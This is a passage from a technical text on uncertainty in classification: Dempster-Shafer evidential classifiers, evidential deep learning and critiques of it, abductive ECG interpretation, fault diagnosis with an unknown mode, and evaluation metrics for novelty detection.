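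Defenders can reply that the result follows from the inputs. Each doctor ruled out the other's favourite diagnosis completely, so if both are right, only meningitis is left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the same numbers. Doctors make mistakes, and a builder can allow for this by moving a tenth of each doctor's mass to the full list of diagnoses. The combined masses are then 0.47 for a tumour, 0.47 for concussion and 0.01 for meningitis, with 0.05 uncommitted.

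This repairs the example, but the builder has to decide how reliable each source is before seeing them disagree. A milder version of the problem is also harder to notice. Suppose both doctors give a tumour 0.99, and one gives the remaining 0.01 to meningitis while the other gives it to concussion. The rule then gives a tumour a mass of 1. The conflict is only 2%, so few people would notice that this certainty is unjustified.

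### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

Philippe Smets responded to Zadeh with the *transferable belief model*, which omits the final division. In the example of the two doctors, a mass of 0.9999 stays on the empty set. Smets read this mass as support for an answer not on the list, such as a fourth disease.

The model therefore separates two cases that an extra class tends to mix up. Mass on the full list means "I do not know", and mass on the empty set means "none of these". But conflict can also arise because one of the doctors is wrong or because the builder treated dependent sources as independent. A high mass on the empty set shows that some assumption has failed, but not necessarily that the list is incomplete.

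### A distance-based classifier

Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, build on a classifier that Denœux published in 2000. It stores a number of *prototypes*, which are typical points of the known classes. A prototype at distance d from the input supports its class with a mass of

α · exp(−(ηd)²)

and leaves the rest on the full list. The constant α, which is below 1, limits the support from any one prototype, and η controls how quickly support falls with distance. Dempster's rule then combines the prototypes. Training sets the constants and the positions of the prototypes, and a prototype may also divide its support among several classes.

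For the running example, we put one prototype for A at 0 and one for B at 4, with α = 0.95 and η = 0.5. Each prototype supports its class with a mass of 0.95 · exp(−d²/4). At x = 2 both distances are 2, so each prototype gives its class 0.35 and leaves 0.65 uncommitted. The conflict is 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12. A alone gets 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, B alone gets the same, and {A, B} gets 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42. Dividing these three masses by 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 gives the first row of the table.

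| Input | Empty set before division | A | B | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| x = 12 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | practically 0 | 10⁻⁷ | practically 1 |
| x = 4.2 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The classifier expresses near-total ignorance at x = 12, where softmax gave B a probability of nearly 1. At x = 2 it expresses doubt and some ignorance, because the input is fairly far from both prototypes. The look-alike at x = 4.2 is again accepted as a B. Its uncommitted mass is 0.06, barely above the 0.05 for the most typical B, at x = 4.

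The mass on the empty set is highest at x = 2, midway between the prototypes, and falls towards zero on both sides. It marks conflict between the two known classes and does not help detect novelty, because a distant prototype in this design no longer supports its class but never provides evidence against it.

This changes if each prototype instead gives a mass of 1 − exp(−d²/4) to "not my class". At x = 12 both classes then have strong evidence against them, and almost all of the mass ends up on the empty set, compared with 0.40 at x = 2 and 0.01 at x = 4.2. Smets's reading now works, but the output is the stronger claim "none of these" instead of "I do not know". This design also makes the division in Dempster's rule dangerous because of Zadeh's problem. At x = 12, nearly all of the little mass that is not in conflict favours B, so division gives B a mass of practically 1 and brings back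 the certainty of softmax.

The uncommitted mass is not a frequency either. At x = 6 it is 0.65, more than at x = 2, although about one B in 44 lies at least that far above the centre. It also depends on the choice of η. Repeated prototypes change the masses too. A second prototype for B at 4 adds no new evidence, but it changes the masses at x = 2 to 0.19 for A and 0.47 for B. The rule treats the two copies as separate evidence, although training can compensate by lowering α for both.

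### Turning masses into a decision

A system that has to pick one class needs probabilities or some other way to rank its options. Smets's answer was the *pignistic transform*, named after the Latin for a bet, which divides the mass of each group equally among its members:

probability of a class = sum of (mass of the group / number of classes in the group), over all groups that contain the class

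At x = 2 each class gets 0.26 + 0.48/2 = 0.5. At x = 12 the uncommitted mass is almost 1, so each class again gets about 0.5. The transform therefore hides the difference between doubt and ignorance. A reject option with a threshold of 0.9 would withhold the answer at x = 12, which it could not do with softmax, but it would treat that input the same as x = 2. Dividing the mass equally also applies the principle of indifference, so the result depends on how many classes are listed.

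Smets intended these probabilities only for making decisions, and kept the masses to represent what the evidence supports. Someone building a classifier can do the same by reporting the uncommitted mass along with the answer.

Tong and colleagues avoid the transform and let the classifier answer with a group of classes. A correct single class has a utility of 1, and a group of two that contains the right class has a utility γ, which the builder sets between 0.5 and 1. A cautious rule scores each answer by its lowest possible utility. At x = 12 with γ = 0.8, "A" and "B" could each have a utility of 0, so the classifier answers {A, B}. An optimistic rule uses the highest possible utility, which is 1 for a single class, so the classifier names a single class. The method combines the two rules, and the weight between them matters a great deal for unfamiliar inputs. Even the cautious rule gives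 {A, B} at both x = 2 and x = 12.

### Evidential classifiers on deep features

Tong and colleagues put this prototype layer on top of neural networks and trained the whole model together. They compared it with the same networks ending in softmax, using the same utilities for both. With three networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy barely changed, going from 89.6% to 89.8%, from 93.5% to 93.6%, and from 99.2% to 99.1%. On recordings of city sounds and on relations between words in a sentence, accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

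The groups were mostly sensible. The classifier labeled one image of a cat as a dog at γ = 0.5 and as {cat, dog} at 0.6. But it labeled an image of an automobile as an airplane up to 0.8 and as {cat, deer, dog, horse} at 0.9, so a larger group did not always include the correct class.

Even ten classes can form 1,023 non-empty groups, so Tong and colleagues kept only groups of classes that the classifier often confused, such as cat with dog and deer with horse. At γ = 0.8, the classifier assigned 13% of test images to a group with this short list and 14% with all groups.

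The measure of novelty detection was how often each classifier answered with the full list of classes. The unknown inputs for CIFAR-10 were handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 images from other classes. With γ between 0.7 and 0.9, the evidential classifiers gave the full list for unknown inputs and for only a few known ones, while the softmax classifiers did not. The evidential classifiers detected more of the digits than of the CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the known classes. With γ below 0.7, none of the classifiers did well.

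Tong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the prototypes, whose support vanishes far from the training data. An ordinary distance detector has the same property, but the comparison did not include one. The experiments are good evidence against softmax but don't show that masses detect novelty better than distance alone.

### Random-set networks

Manchingal's network instead has one output for each of a limited number of groups of classes, and each output predicts the belief in its group. The training target is 1 for every group that contains the correct class and 0 for the others. Two penalties discourage negative masses and masses that sum to more than 1. After training, the system sets any remaining negative masses to zero and, if the masses sum to less than 1, assigns the difference to the full list of classes.

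To choose the groups, a preliminary step takes features from a trained network, reduces them to three dimensions, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and keeps the groups of classes whose distributions overlap most. In addition to the single classes, the classifier used 20 groups for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 3,000 for ImageNet.

Manchingal compared the random-set network with other methods, all using ResNet50. The table gives the AUROC for a standard network, an ensemble of five networks and the random-set network.

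| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Standard | Ensemble | Random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Intel Image (scenery) | 0.878 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.838 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| MNIST (digits) | K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.945 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.543 | 0.554 | 0.604 |

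The random-set network did best throughout. It was also slightly more accurate on known classes, at 93.5% on CIFAR-10 compared with 92.1% for the standard network. In a small test on text, with BBC news topics as the known classes and tweets as the unknown inputs, its AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.567 for a standard classifier.

ImageNet-O is the hardest case because its makers chose images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes but that a trained classifier had confidently assigned to one of them. Even with the improvement, the network did only a little better than guessing on these images. The gap between belief and plausibility for the predicted class, which should be the most direct measure of ignorance, averaged 0.24 on ImageNet and 0.27 on ImageNet-O. The averages were much further apart for CIFAR-10 (0.007) and SVHN (0.26).

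Two features of the design limit how well these numbers measure ignorance. Manchingal compares the other methods' uncertainty measures with the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, which is the same for x = 2 and x = 12 in the running example. The design also excludes the empty set, because no training label could correspond to it, and Manchingal acknowledges that this keeps the closed-world assumption.

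The training target also contains no ignorance. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network minimizes the loss by setting its belief in each group to the probability that the group contains the correct class. At x = 2 the outputs would be 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for {A, B}, which leaves a mass of 0 on {A, B}. Ignorance should disappear once the data are unlimited, but the loss does not determine how much mass groups should have before then. That amount depends on how the network happens to fall short of a perfect fit.

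### Evidential deep learning

The most popular method in this family is simpler. Sensoy and colleagues proposed *evidential deep learning* in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). The network replaces softmax with a function that turns each score into an amount of evidence e, which can't be negative. With K classes,

S = K + sum of all e

belief in a class = e / S

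uncertainty = K / S

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that this uncertainty is the belief mass on the full set of classes. Builders who need probabilities usually divide this mass equally among the classes.

| Evidence for A and B | Belief in A | Belief in B | Uncertainty | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
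| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 18 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The formulas match Walley's model for counts, with evidence in place of past cases and s = K. Belief is the lower end of Walley's range, and uncertainty is the range's width. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also describes K as a prior weight. The uncertainty therefore depends on the number of classes. A total evidence of 10 leaves an uncertainty of 0.17 with two classes and 0.99 with a thousand.

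The method takes little compute because it needs only one network and one pass through it. The important difference from Walley's model is that the evidence comes from the network, which learns how much to produce by minimising a loss, rather than from counting cases.

### Whether the loss can teach a network its ignorance

The evidence defines a distribution over possible class probabilities. This distribution is wide when there is little evidence and narrow when there is a lot. The main part of the loss averages the ordinary prediction error over the distribution. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) gives a version based on log probability. At x = 2, where half of the training labels are A and half are B, the average loss is as follows.

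| Evidence for each class | Uncertainty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.719 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.696 |
| without limit | 0 | 0.693 |

The loss falls as the network outputs more evidence, because the best single prediction here is 0.5 and a wide distribution includes worse predictions, which raise the average loss. Jürgens and colleagues (2024) proved the general result. As *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises it, the distributions that minimise these losses put all their probability on a single point, so they can't represent epistemic uncertainty properly.

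In practice, a second term in the loss limits the evidence by penalising evidence for the wrong class. The uncertainty then depends on the weight the builder gives this penalty. At x = 2, the total loss is lowest at an uncertainty of about 0.75 if the weight is 1, 0.26 if it is 0.1, and 0.04 if it is 0.01. For a network that can fit each input freely, these figures are the same whether the training set has ten cases at x = 2 or ten thousand. With the same increase in cases, Walley's range with s = 2 would narrow from 0.17 to 0.0002.

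Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had raised the broader problem in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022). They point out that most methods have settings that directly change the amount of epistemic uncertainty, making it largely arbitrary. They also note that it has no true value to compare it with, because it is not a property of the data. Manchingal cites them for finding that evidential methods often do not become less uncertain as data accumulate. Shen and colleagues (2024) voice similar doubts, asking in their paper's title whether the method's abilities are "a mirage".

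The lack of a true value is a problem for every method in this family, including Walley's model, which requires a choice of s, and the prototype classifier, which requires a choice of η. The insensitivity to the amount of data is a more specific and more damaging problem, because epistemic uncertainty differs from doubt mainly in that it responds to the amount of data.

The loss also doesn't constrain the network's outputs where there are no training data. Suppose the network's scores are the earlier pair, 0 for A and 4x − 8 for B, and it converts them to evidence with the usual function, log(1 + exp(score)). The uncertainty is then 0.59 at x = 2, 0.19 at x = 4 and 0.05 at x = 12, so the input farthest from the training data appears to have the most evidence. With the other pair, −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2, the uncertainty at x = 12 is almost 1. Whether the method detects novelty therefore depends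 on which scores the network learned, as with the energy score.

### Replies to the criticism

The usual reply to this objection is to make weaker claims for the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* uses the method to estimate how relevant search results are from users' clicks. It acknowledges that, in theory, its training does not produce a distribution of the right shape and, like earlier work, advises treating the result as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure. Its own safeguards are early stopping and a loss term that rewards spreading belief over all explanations that fit the data about equally well.

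This position is reasonable for someone who only needs to rank inputs by uncertainty. However, an uncertainty of 0.3 no longer means that 30% of the belief is uncommitted, and a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

Other researchers are still revising the method. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) offers a more flexible variant, and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) reworks the method from a Bayesian perspective. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) examines how to judge whether such a classifier's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated.

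A more direct remedy is to compute the evidence from the training data instead of learning it through the loss. Posterior Network, an earlier method, does this by estimating how densely each class's examples lie around the input. With 1,000 examples of each class in the running example, the evidence for a class can be set to 1,000 times its density at x. The uncertainty is then 0.02 at x = 2, practically 1 at x = 12 and 0.005 at x = 4.2. This measure separates doubt from ignorance and shrinks as data accumulate, but it relies on a good density estimate, and more data would only strengthen the classification of x = 4.2 as B.

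## Leaving part of the evidence unexplained

The methods so far give one answer for the whole input, even if only part of it is hard to understand. A ten-second heart recording may contain a dozen clear beats and a burst of noise. A doctor would want to know the rhythm of the beats and which part of the signal that rhythm does not explain. Teijeiro and Félix designed a system that can report both by replacing classification with *abduction*, or inferring the hypothesis that best explains the data.

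Teijeiro and Félix use the example of a patient whose heart suddenly races while their blood pressure falls. A rule can label this "shock due to blood loss", but in a classifier the label only summarises the two symptoms. If we treat blood loss as a hypothesis about the cause, it predicts other signs, such as pale skin and thirst. We can look for them and drop the hypothesis if another explains the findings better. A classifier cannot withdraw its conclusion, so an early mistake affects every later stage of processing.

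### Patterns and constraints

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A normal beat begins with a small P wave, followed by a sharp spike called the QRS complex and then a T wave. The system starts from a set of *observations*, each with a type, a start, an end and measured attributes. One example is a P wave with an amplitude of 0.17 millivolts that lasts 117 milliseconds.

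An *abstraction pattern* specifies which observations would support a hypothesis and what constraints they must satisfy. In the pattern for a normal heartbeat, the QRS complex must start 100 to 210 milliseconds after the P wave starts, and the T wave must start 80 to 120 milliseconds after the QRS complex ends. The pattern also limits how long each wave may last.

Once the system accepts a hypothesis, it uses that hypothesis as a new observation, so waves can serve as evidence for beats, and beats for rhythms. Some patterns have no fixed length. In *bigeminy*, for instance, normal and premature beats alternate, and a set of rules extends the pattern as long as the alternation continues.

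### The cycle of hypothesis and test

Suppose the system has found a P wave that starts at 0.300 seconds and a QRS complex from 0.463 to 0.549 seconds. It takes the P wave first and hypothesizes a normal beat. That hypothesis predicts a QRS complex starting between 0.400 and 0.510 seconds, and the one at 0.463 fits.

The hypothesis also predicts a T wave starting between 0.629 and 0.669 seconds. The initial observations don't include one, so the system searches for it in that part of the raw signal. If it finds a suitable wave, the evidence for a normal beat is complete. Otherwise the system tries another hypothesis. It can also set an observation aside as unintelligible and move on.

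### Choosing an interpretation

An *interpretation* is a set of hypotheses. Ideally, it explains every observation, never explains an observation with two mutually exclusive hypotheses, and uses as few hypotheses as possible. Teijeiro and Félix prove that finding such an interpretation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. A complete explanation may not exist, because no realistic set of patterns covers everything that can happen.

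Their algorithm, CONSTRUE, therefore looks for a good interpretation without guaranteeing the best one. It ranks candidates by

coverage = observations explained / observations of a type that some pattern can explain

and prefers fewer hypotheses when coverage is equal. It keeps extending the most promising candidates and stops if one reaches full coverage. If none does, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

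Observations left uncovered express partial ignorance. The empty interpretation, which contains no hypotheses, expresses total ignorance.

For the running example, we can write one pattern per class that accepts any x within 2.58 of the class centre, which includes 99% of the class.

| Input | Patterns that fit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | A and B | "A" or "B", equally good |
| x = 12 | none | empty |
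| x = 4.2 | B | "B" |

These answers match the prediction sets at a 1% error level, except that an empty prediction set rules out both classes, while the empty interpretation means only that nothing has been explained. Abduction adds little when there is only one measurement.

The difference appears when an input has several parts. Suppose an instrument measures the same object five times and reports 3.6, 4.4, 12, 4.1 and 3.8. Readings of a B have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the five readings is 5.58, so a classifier that uses only the average outputs "B" with near certainty. A novelty detector on the average flags the whole input, because 5.58 is 3.5 standard errors above 4. The abductive answer is "B", with the third reading left unexplained.

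### Two noise marks in record 112

Teijeiro and Félix illustrate partial ignorance with record 112 of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of 48 half-hour ECG recordings. A separate program had marked the heartbeats it detected, but in one stretch of about ten seconds, the eighth and ninth marks were noise.

A classifier given these marks has to label both as some kind of beat. Since they come at the wrong times, it may report an arrhythmia the patient does not have. The abductive system explained all the other marks as one normal rhythm and left these two unexplained. A reviewer can see which marks the explanation omits, and the rest of the recording remains usable.

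The same principle can lead to a more complicated answer. In *atrial fibrillation*, the upper chambers of the heart contract erratically, making the beats irregular. Many detectors look only for irregular intervals between beats. Teijeiro and Félix show a recording from a home-monitoring study that such a detector would classify as atrial fibrillation. Their system instead found a slow rhythm with one premature beat, then six beats of *trigeminy* (a premature beat after every two normal ones), and finally another premature beat.

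This interpretation needs more hypotheses than atrial fibrillation, but it also explains some small P waves, which do not occur during atrial fibrillation. The system therefore preferred it for its higher coverage. The example depends on those small waves being real, since noise that resembled P waves would count against a correct diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in the same way.

### How often the dropped marks were noise

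An earlier study, *Using temporal abduction for biosignal interpretation* (Teijeiro, Félix and Presedo, 2015), gives the best evidence on whether the system leaves out the right things. It used a simpler abductive system to correct the marks from an existing heartbeat detector. The simpler system had only four rhythm patterns: normal, slow and fast rhythms, and a single premature beat. It removed marks that did not fit and searched for beats that a rhythm predicted but the detector had missed.

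The table shows results for 20 MIT-BIH recordings. Sensitivity is the share of real beats that have a mark, and precision is the share of marks that are real beats.

| Recording | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 99.95% | 99.62% | 98.58% | 99.64% |
| 112 | 100% | 100% | 99.91% | 100% |
| 108 | 99.59% | 95.54% | 86.20% | 97.79% |
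| 123 | 100% | 99.84% | 100% | 99.06% |

On record 112, the system removed every false mark without losing a real beat. On record 123, where the detector had made no mistakes, the corrections lowered sensitivity to 99.84% and added false marks, which made up nearly 1% of the final total.

Record 108 shows the trade-off most clearly. For every 1,000 real beats, false marks fell from about 159 to 22, but missed beats rose from 4 to 45. In net terms, nearly a quarter of the marks the system removed were real beats. The proportion is about the same over all 20 recordings, although far fewer marks were involved. A builder therefore could not safely assume that an uncovered mark was noise, although it usually was.

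Teijeiro and colleagues chose recordings with regular rhythms and premature beats, the rhythms their patterns describe. The final output kept only beats that belonged to a rhythm pattern, so the system might have discarded many real beats in recordings with unlisted rhythms. This test could not measure how many.

### Heartbeat labels and later work

A fuller version, described in *Heartbeat classification using abstract features from the abductive interpretation of the ECG* by Teijeiro, Félix and colleagues, groups similar beats and uses rules to label each group by beat type. The main task is to find *ectopic* beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker, either in the lower chambers (ventricular) or above them (supraventricular). The results below compare this method with two versions of an earlier one by Llamedo and colleagues on the full MIT-BIH database.

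| Method | Ventricular sensitivity | Ventricular precision | Supraventricular sensitivity | Supraventricular precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive, automatic | 92.8% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 84.5% |
| Llamedo, automatic | 80% | 82% | 76% | 43% |
| Llamedo, with expert help | 90% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The abductive system did much better than the earlier automatic method, especially in precision on supraventricular beats, which are hard to recognise by shape alone. It performed almost as well as the version that needs an expert for each patient. These figures measure how well the system labels beats, not whether the evidence it left unexplained was really unintelligible.

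Teijeiro and colleagues make admitting ignorance one of their design principles, partly because beats that fit no class reveal gaps in the system's knowledge. This principle is less prominent in their later work. *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records* (Teijeiro, García and colleagues, 2017) describes their entry in a competition to sort recordings into four classes: normal, atrial fibrillation, other anomaly and noisy. The abductive stage still dropped marks that fitted no rhythm, but learned classifiers then used its results to choose one of the four classes.

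The entry ranked first with a score of 0.83. The score averages results on the first three classes, so recognising noisy recordings does not directly raise it. The organisers had not published their labelling criteria. The team worked some of them out, but hand-written rules still did worse than the learned classifiers. In *Abductive reasoning as the basis to reproduce expert criteria*, Teijeiro, García and colleagues (2018) continued to use abductive interpretation to supply features for detecting atrial fibrillation, other arrhythmias and noise.

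### An explicit unknown fault

Engineers who diagnose faulty devices had met a similar problem decades earlier. Some early programs listed the known ways a component could fail, and when a component failed in some other way, they made useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis. Later programs modelled only correct behaviour. They could detect unforeseen faults, but they gave absurd explanations, such as a light bulb that stays lit when disconnected, the same weight as common ones.

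de Kleer and Williams (1989), in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, combined the two approaches. Their program, Sherlock, gives each component a list of possible modes, some correct and some faulty, and adds an *unknown mode*. This mode predicts nothing, so no measurement can contradict it.

Their example has three inverters in a row, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With an input of 0, the final output should be 1, but it is 0. An inverter may be stuck at 0, stuck at 1 or failing in an unknown way. For each inverter, the most likely fault has a prior probability of 0.008, and an unknown failure has a prior probability of 0.001.

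A known fault that correctly predicts a measurement keeps its full weight. The unknown mode makes no prediction, so Sherlock gives each of the two possible outputs a probability of one half, and its weight halves with each measurement. Suppose a second test, with an input of 1, also gives an output of 0, as the known faults predict. The two most likely diagnoses then each have a probability of 0.45, while an unknown fault in any particular inverter has a probability of only 0.014.

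If the second output had been 1, no combination of the listed faults could have explained the two tests, because a stuck inverter makes the final output the same for every input. Sherlock would have inferred that at least one inverter was failing in an unknown way, with a probability of about one third for each. This result would have shown roughly where its knowledge was incomplete, and Sherlock could then have chosen a measurement to find the inverter.

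Hamscher (1991), in *Principles of Diagnosis*, describes two definitions of a diagnosis. The first requires a diagnosis to be consistent with the symptoms, and the second requires the proposed disorders to account for all of them. Sherlock uses the first definition. CONSTRUE is meant to satisfy the second but accepts an incomplete account.

Sherlock has the advantage of giving the unknown mode a probability, which lets it compare an unknown fault with the known explanations. But it needs a basis for that probability, and de Kleer and Williams acknowledge that treating all outputs as equally likely is sometimes invalid. The program also assumes that every fault lies in a listed component. *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, by Kuhn and de Kleer, describes failures caused by interactions between components that each meet their specifications. A separate unknown mode for each component does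 not describe these failures well.

### A wrong explanation with full coverage

CONSTRUE has no probability for "something else". It ranks explanations by coverage first, so any consistent explanation of all the evidence ranks above one that leaves some out. Applying the constraints from the heartbeat detection study to a simple case shows the danger of this.

Suppose a heart beats every 800 milliseconds, and the detector adds one false mark halfway between the fourth and fifth of eight beats. The patterns for regular rhythms need at least three beats, and a fast rhythm allows intervals of 200 to 600 milliseconds.

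| Interpretation | Marks explained | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| One normal rhythm | 8 of 9 | 1 |
| Normal rhythm, three fast beats, normal rhythm | 9 of 9 | 3 |

The first interpretation is correct, but the second ranks higher. The false mark is 400 milliseconds from the real beat on either side, which satisfies every constraint on a fast rhythm. The system therefore interprets the noise as a brief arrhythmia and leaves no evidence unexplained that could warn the reviewer. More evidence, such as P and T waves, might rule out this interpretation, but only if the patterns require those waves. In the heartbeat classification study, one pattern for a beat requires only a QRS complex so that the system can cope with poor signals.

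Teijeiro and Félix recognise part of this problem. A hypothesis in their system is either consistent with the evidence or not, so the system doesn't favour common explanations over very unusual ones. They suggest adding probabilities. A penalty for each extra hypothesis would also help, if it were large enough to outweigh one unexplained mark.

### The list of patterns

The patterns come from experts and take considerable work to write. Their exact limits determine what counts as unexplained. Under the pattern for a normal beat, a QRS complex that starts 209 milliseconds after the P wave fits perfectly, while one that starts at 211 milliseconds doesn't fit at all. The more general heartbeat pattern in the classification study allows up to 300 milliseconds, so it accepts a delay of 250 milliseconds that the normal-beat pattern can't explain.

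The list of patterns is finite, like a classifier's list of classes. The classification study has 11 patterns for the heart's rhythm. An unlisted rhythm may be left unexplained, which is better than forcing it into a class, but it may also satisfy the constraints of a listed rhythm. At x = 4.2, for example, the look-alike satisfies the pattern for B. The system could detect the difference only if the input included another observation that the patterns for B did not explain.

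When a program leaves evidence unexplained, the reason is still unknown. The evidence may be noise, it may come from a process missing from the list, or the listed patterns could explain it but the search failed to find that explanation. In the heartbeat detection study, the program restricted its search to four candidates whenever interpretation took longer than the recording, so a faster computer could explain some of the evidence it left uncovered.

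### Separate detectors for parts of the input

A classifier could give some of the same answers if it examined parts of the input separately. In the earlier example, a builder could apply a novelty detector to each of the five readings, drop any it flags, and classify the rest. With a 1% false-alarm rate per reading, this would flag the reading of 12 and answer "B". About 5% of genuine inputs would have at least one reading flagged by mistake, the same as with the abductive pattern.

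Separate detectors are less useful when the parts look normal on their own. A noise spike may be shaped like a heartbeat and be suspicious only because of its timing. Catching it requires a model of the whole sequence that treats each mark as either a beat in some rhythm or a stray. Such a model could also give the probability that each mark is a stray, which CONSTRUE does not do.

So to leave part of the evidence unexplained, a system needs an input with identifiable parts, some knowledge of how they fit together, and the option to leave some of them out. It doesn't need abduction, but abduction also lets it search for evidence that a hypothesis predicts, as it does for missed beats, and trace why it rejected an alternative. These benefits are worth the work of writing patterns in a field like cardiology, where handbooks already describe the normal intervals and rhythms. Nobody has a comparable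 set of rules for photographs of animals, so a builder would probably have to learn the parts and their relations from data.

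## Testing whether a classifier recognises what it does not know

An ordinary test set contains only known classes, so a classifier can do very well on it and still confidently mislabel everything unfamiliar. A builder has to test the classifier on classes it never trained on. The results depend heavily on which classes those are, so it helps to choose them before seeing any results.

### Building the test

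Testing starts with a list of the unknown classes likely to turn up in use. Hendrickx and colleagues mention sources of unfamiliar inputs such as broken sensors, deliberate attacks, and new kinds of case that appear over time. The list should also include likely look-alikes, such as a rare disease that resembles a common one. If the system is already running, the expert-labelled sample for a Good–Turing estimate will reveal some of the missing classes.

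The test should hold out whole classes, because holding out single cases only tests whether the classifier recognises new members of classes it has already learned. If classes outside the classifier's list are hard to collect, a builder can remove some known classes from training and use them as unknowns, then repeat the test with different ones removed. The number of held-out classes matters more than the number of images, because a detector's results on photographs of the same species tend to be alike. A detector that recognised all ten of ten randomly chosen classes as unknown could still miss about a quarter of similar classes (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

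The held-out classes should include some close to the known classes and some far from them, and they should differ from the known classes in content, not merely in file format. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of novelty detectors, left out two popular collections because obvious artifacts in the images made detection trivial. It also removed 1,203 images from another collection because their content overlapped with the known classes.

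Evaluators should fix every threshold and setting before looking at the test classes. If tuning requires unknown inputs, they should come from classes that are not in the test. Zhang and colleagues followed this rule and noted that the detectors in several earlier papers had been tuned on the test data.

Finally, the results should show doubt and novelty separately for each group of inputs. The table does this for the combined rule in the running example, with thresholds of 0.9 for class confidence and 0.013 for density. The three unknown classes are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 0.2.

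| Inputs | Right answer | Wrong answer | Withheld for doubt | Flagged as novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 91.7% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Unknown, centred on 4.5 | none | 99.98% | under 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Unknown, centred on 12 | none | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 100% |
| Unknown, centred on 2 | none | 0.6% | 99.4% | practically 0% |

Averaged over the three unknown classes, the system withholds two thirds of its answers, but that figure does not describe any of the three. Counting only rejections would also make the last row look like a success. The system withholds those answers but gives the wrong reason, so a reviewer would waste time trying to decide between A and B.

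A benchmark builder must also decide whether a detector should accept images of known classes that look different from the training images, such as blurred photographs. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should, because a blurred dog is still a dog. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark of medical images, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that a hospital may want to know when images come from a different scanner, because the classifier may be less accurate on them. Either choice can be right, but it changes which detector scores best.

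### What the usual measures hide

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose two detectors produce normally distributed novelty scores, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for known inputs. For unknown inputs, detector 1's scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and detector 2's have mean 1.9 and standard deviation 1.

| Measure | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
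| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Unknown inputs accepted when 95% of known ones are accepted | 25% | 40% |
| Known inputs flagged when 95% of unknown ones are caught | 61% | 40% |
| Unknown inputs caught when 1% of known ones are flagged | 63% | 33% |

The two detectors have the same AUROC, but detector 1 catches nearly twice as many unknown inputs if the builder can accept only 1% false alarms. Detector 2 is better if almost all unknown inputs must be caught.

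A score with a high AUROC can still accept many unknown inputs. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.91 for the energy score, with ImageNet as the known classes and photographs of scenes as the unknown inputs. Its FPR@95 was 46%, meaning that at the threshold where it accepted 95% of the known inputs, it also accepted 46% of the scenes.

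FPR@95 describes a single threshold, at which the system flags 5% of known inputs. This may be far more than reviewers can handle, and the measure doesn't show what happens at a stricter setting. Researchers also define it in two ways, shown in the second and third rows of the table. Gutbrod and colleagues fix the share of known inputs accepted, as in the earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues count unknown inputs as the positive cases, so a "false positive" is a known input wrongly flagged. For detector 1, one definition gives 25% and the other 61%, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

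The area under the risk-coverage curve has a different weakness, which is that a single confident error can change it a lot. The area averages the error rate among accepted answers over all levels of coverage, and at low coverage few answers are accepted, so one error raises the rate sharply. With 1,000 cases, an error in the system's most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error in an answer ranked in the middle.

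In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that one method was more accurate than another on CIFAR-10 and better at ranking its errors below its correct answers, yet had a worse area under the risk-coverage curve. The cause was a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by all cases instead of by accepted cases. If a system accepts 50 of 100 cases and gets 5 wrong, the usual risk is 10% and theirs is 5%. The area under the new curve is

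(1 − r) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

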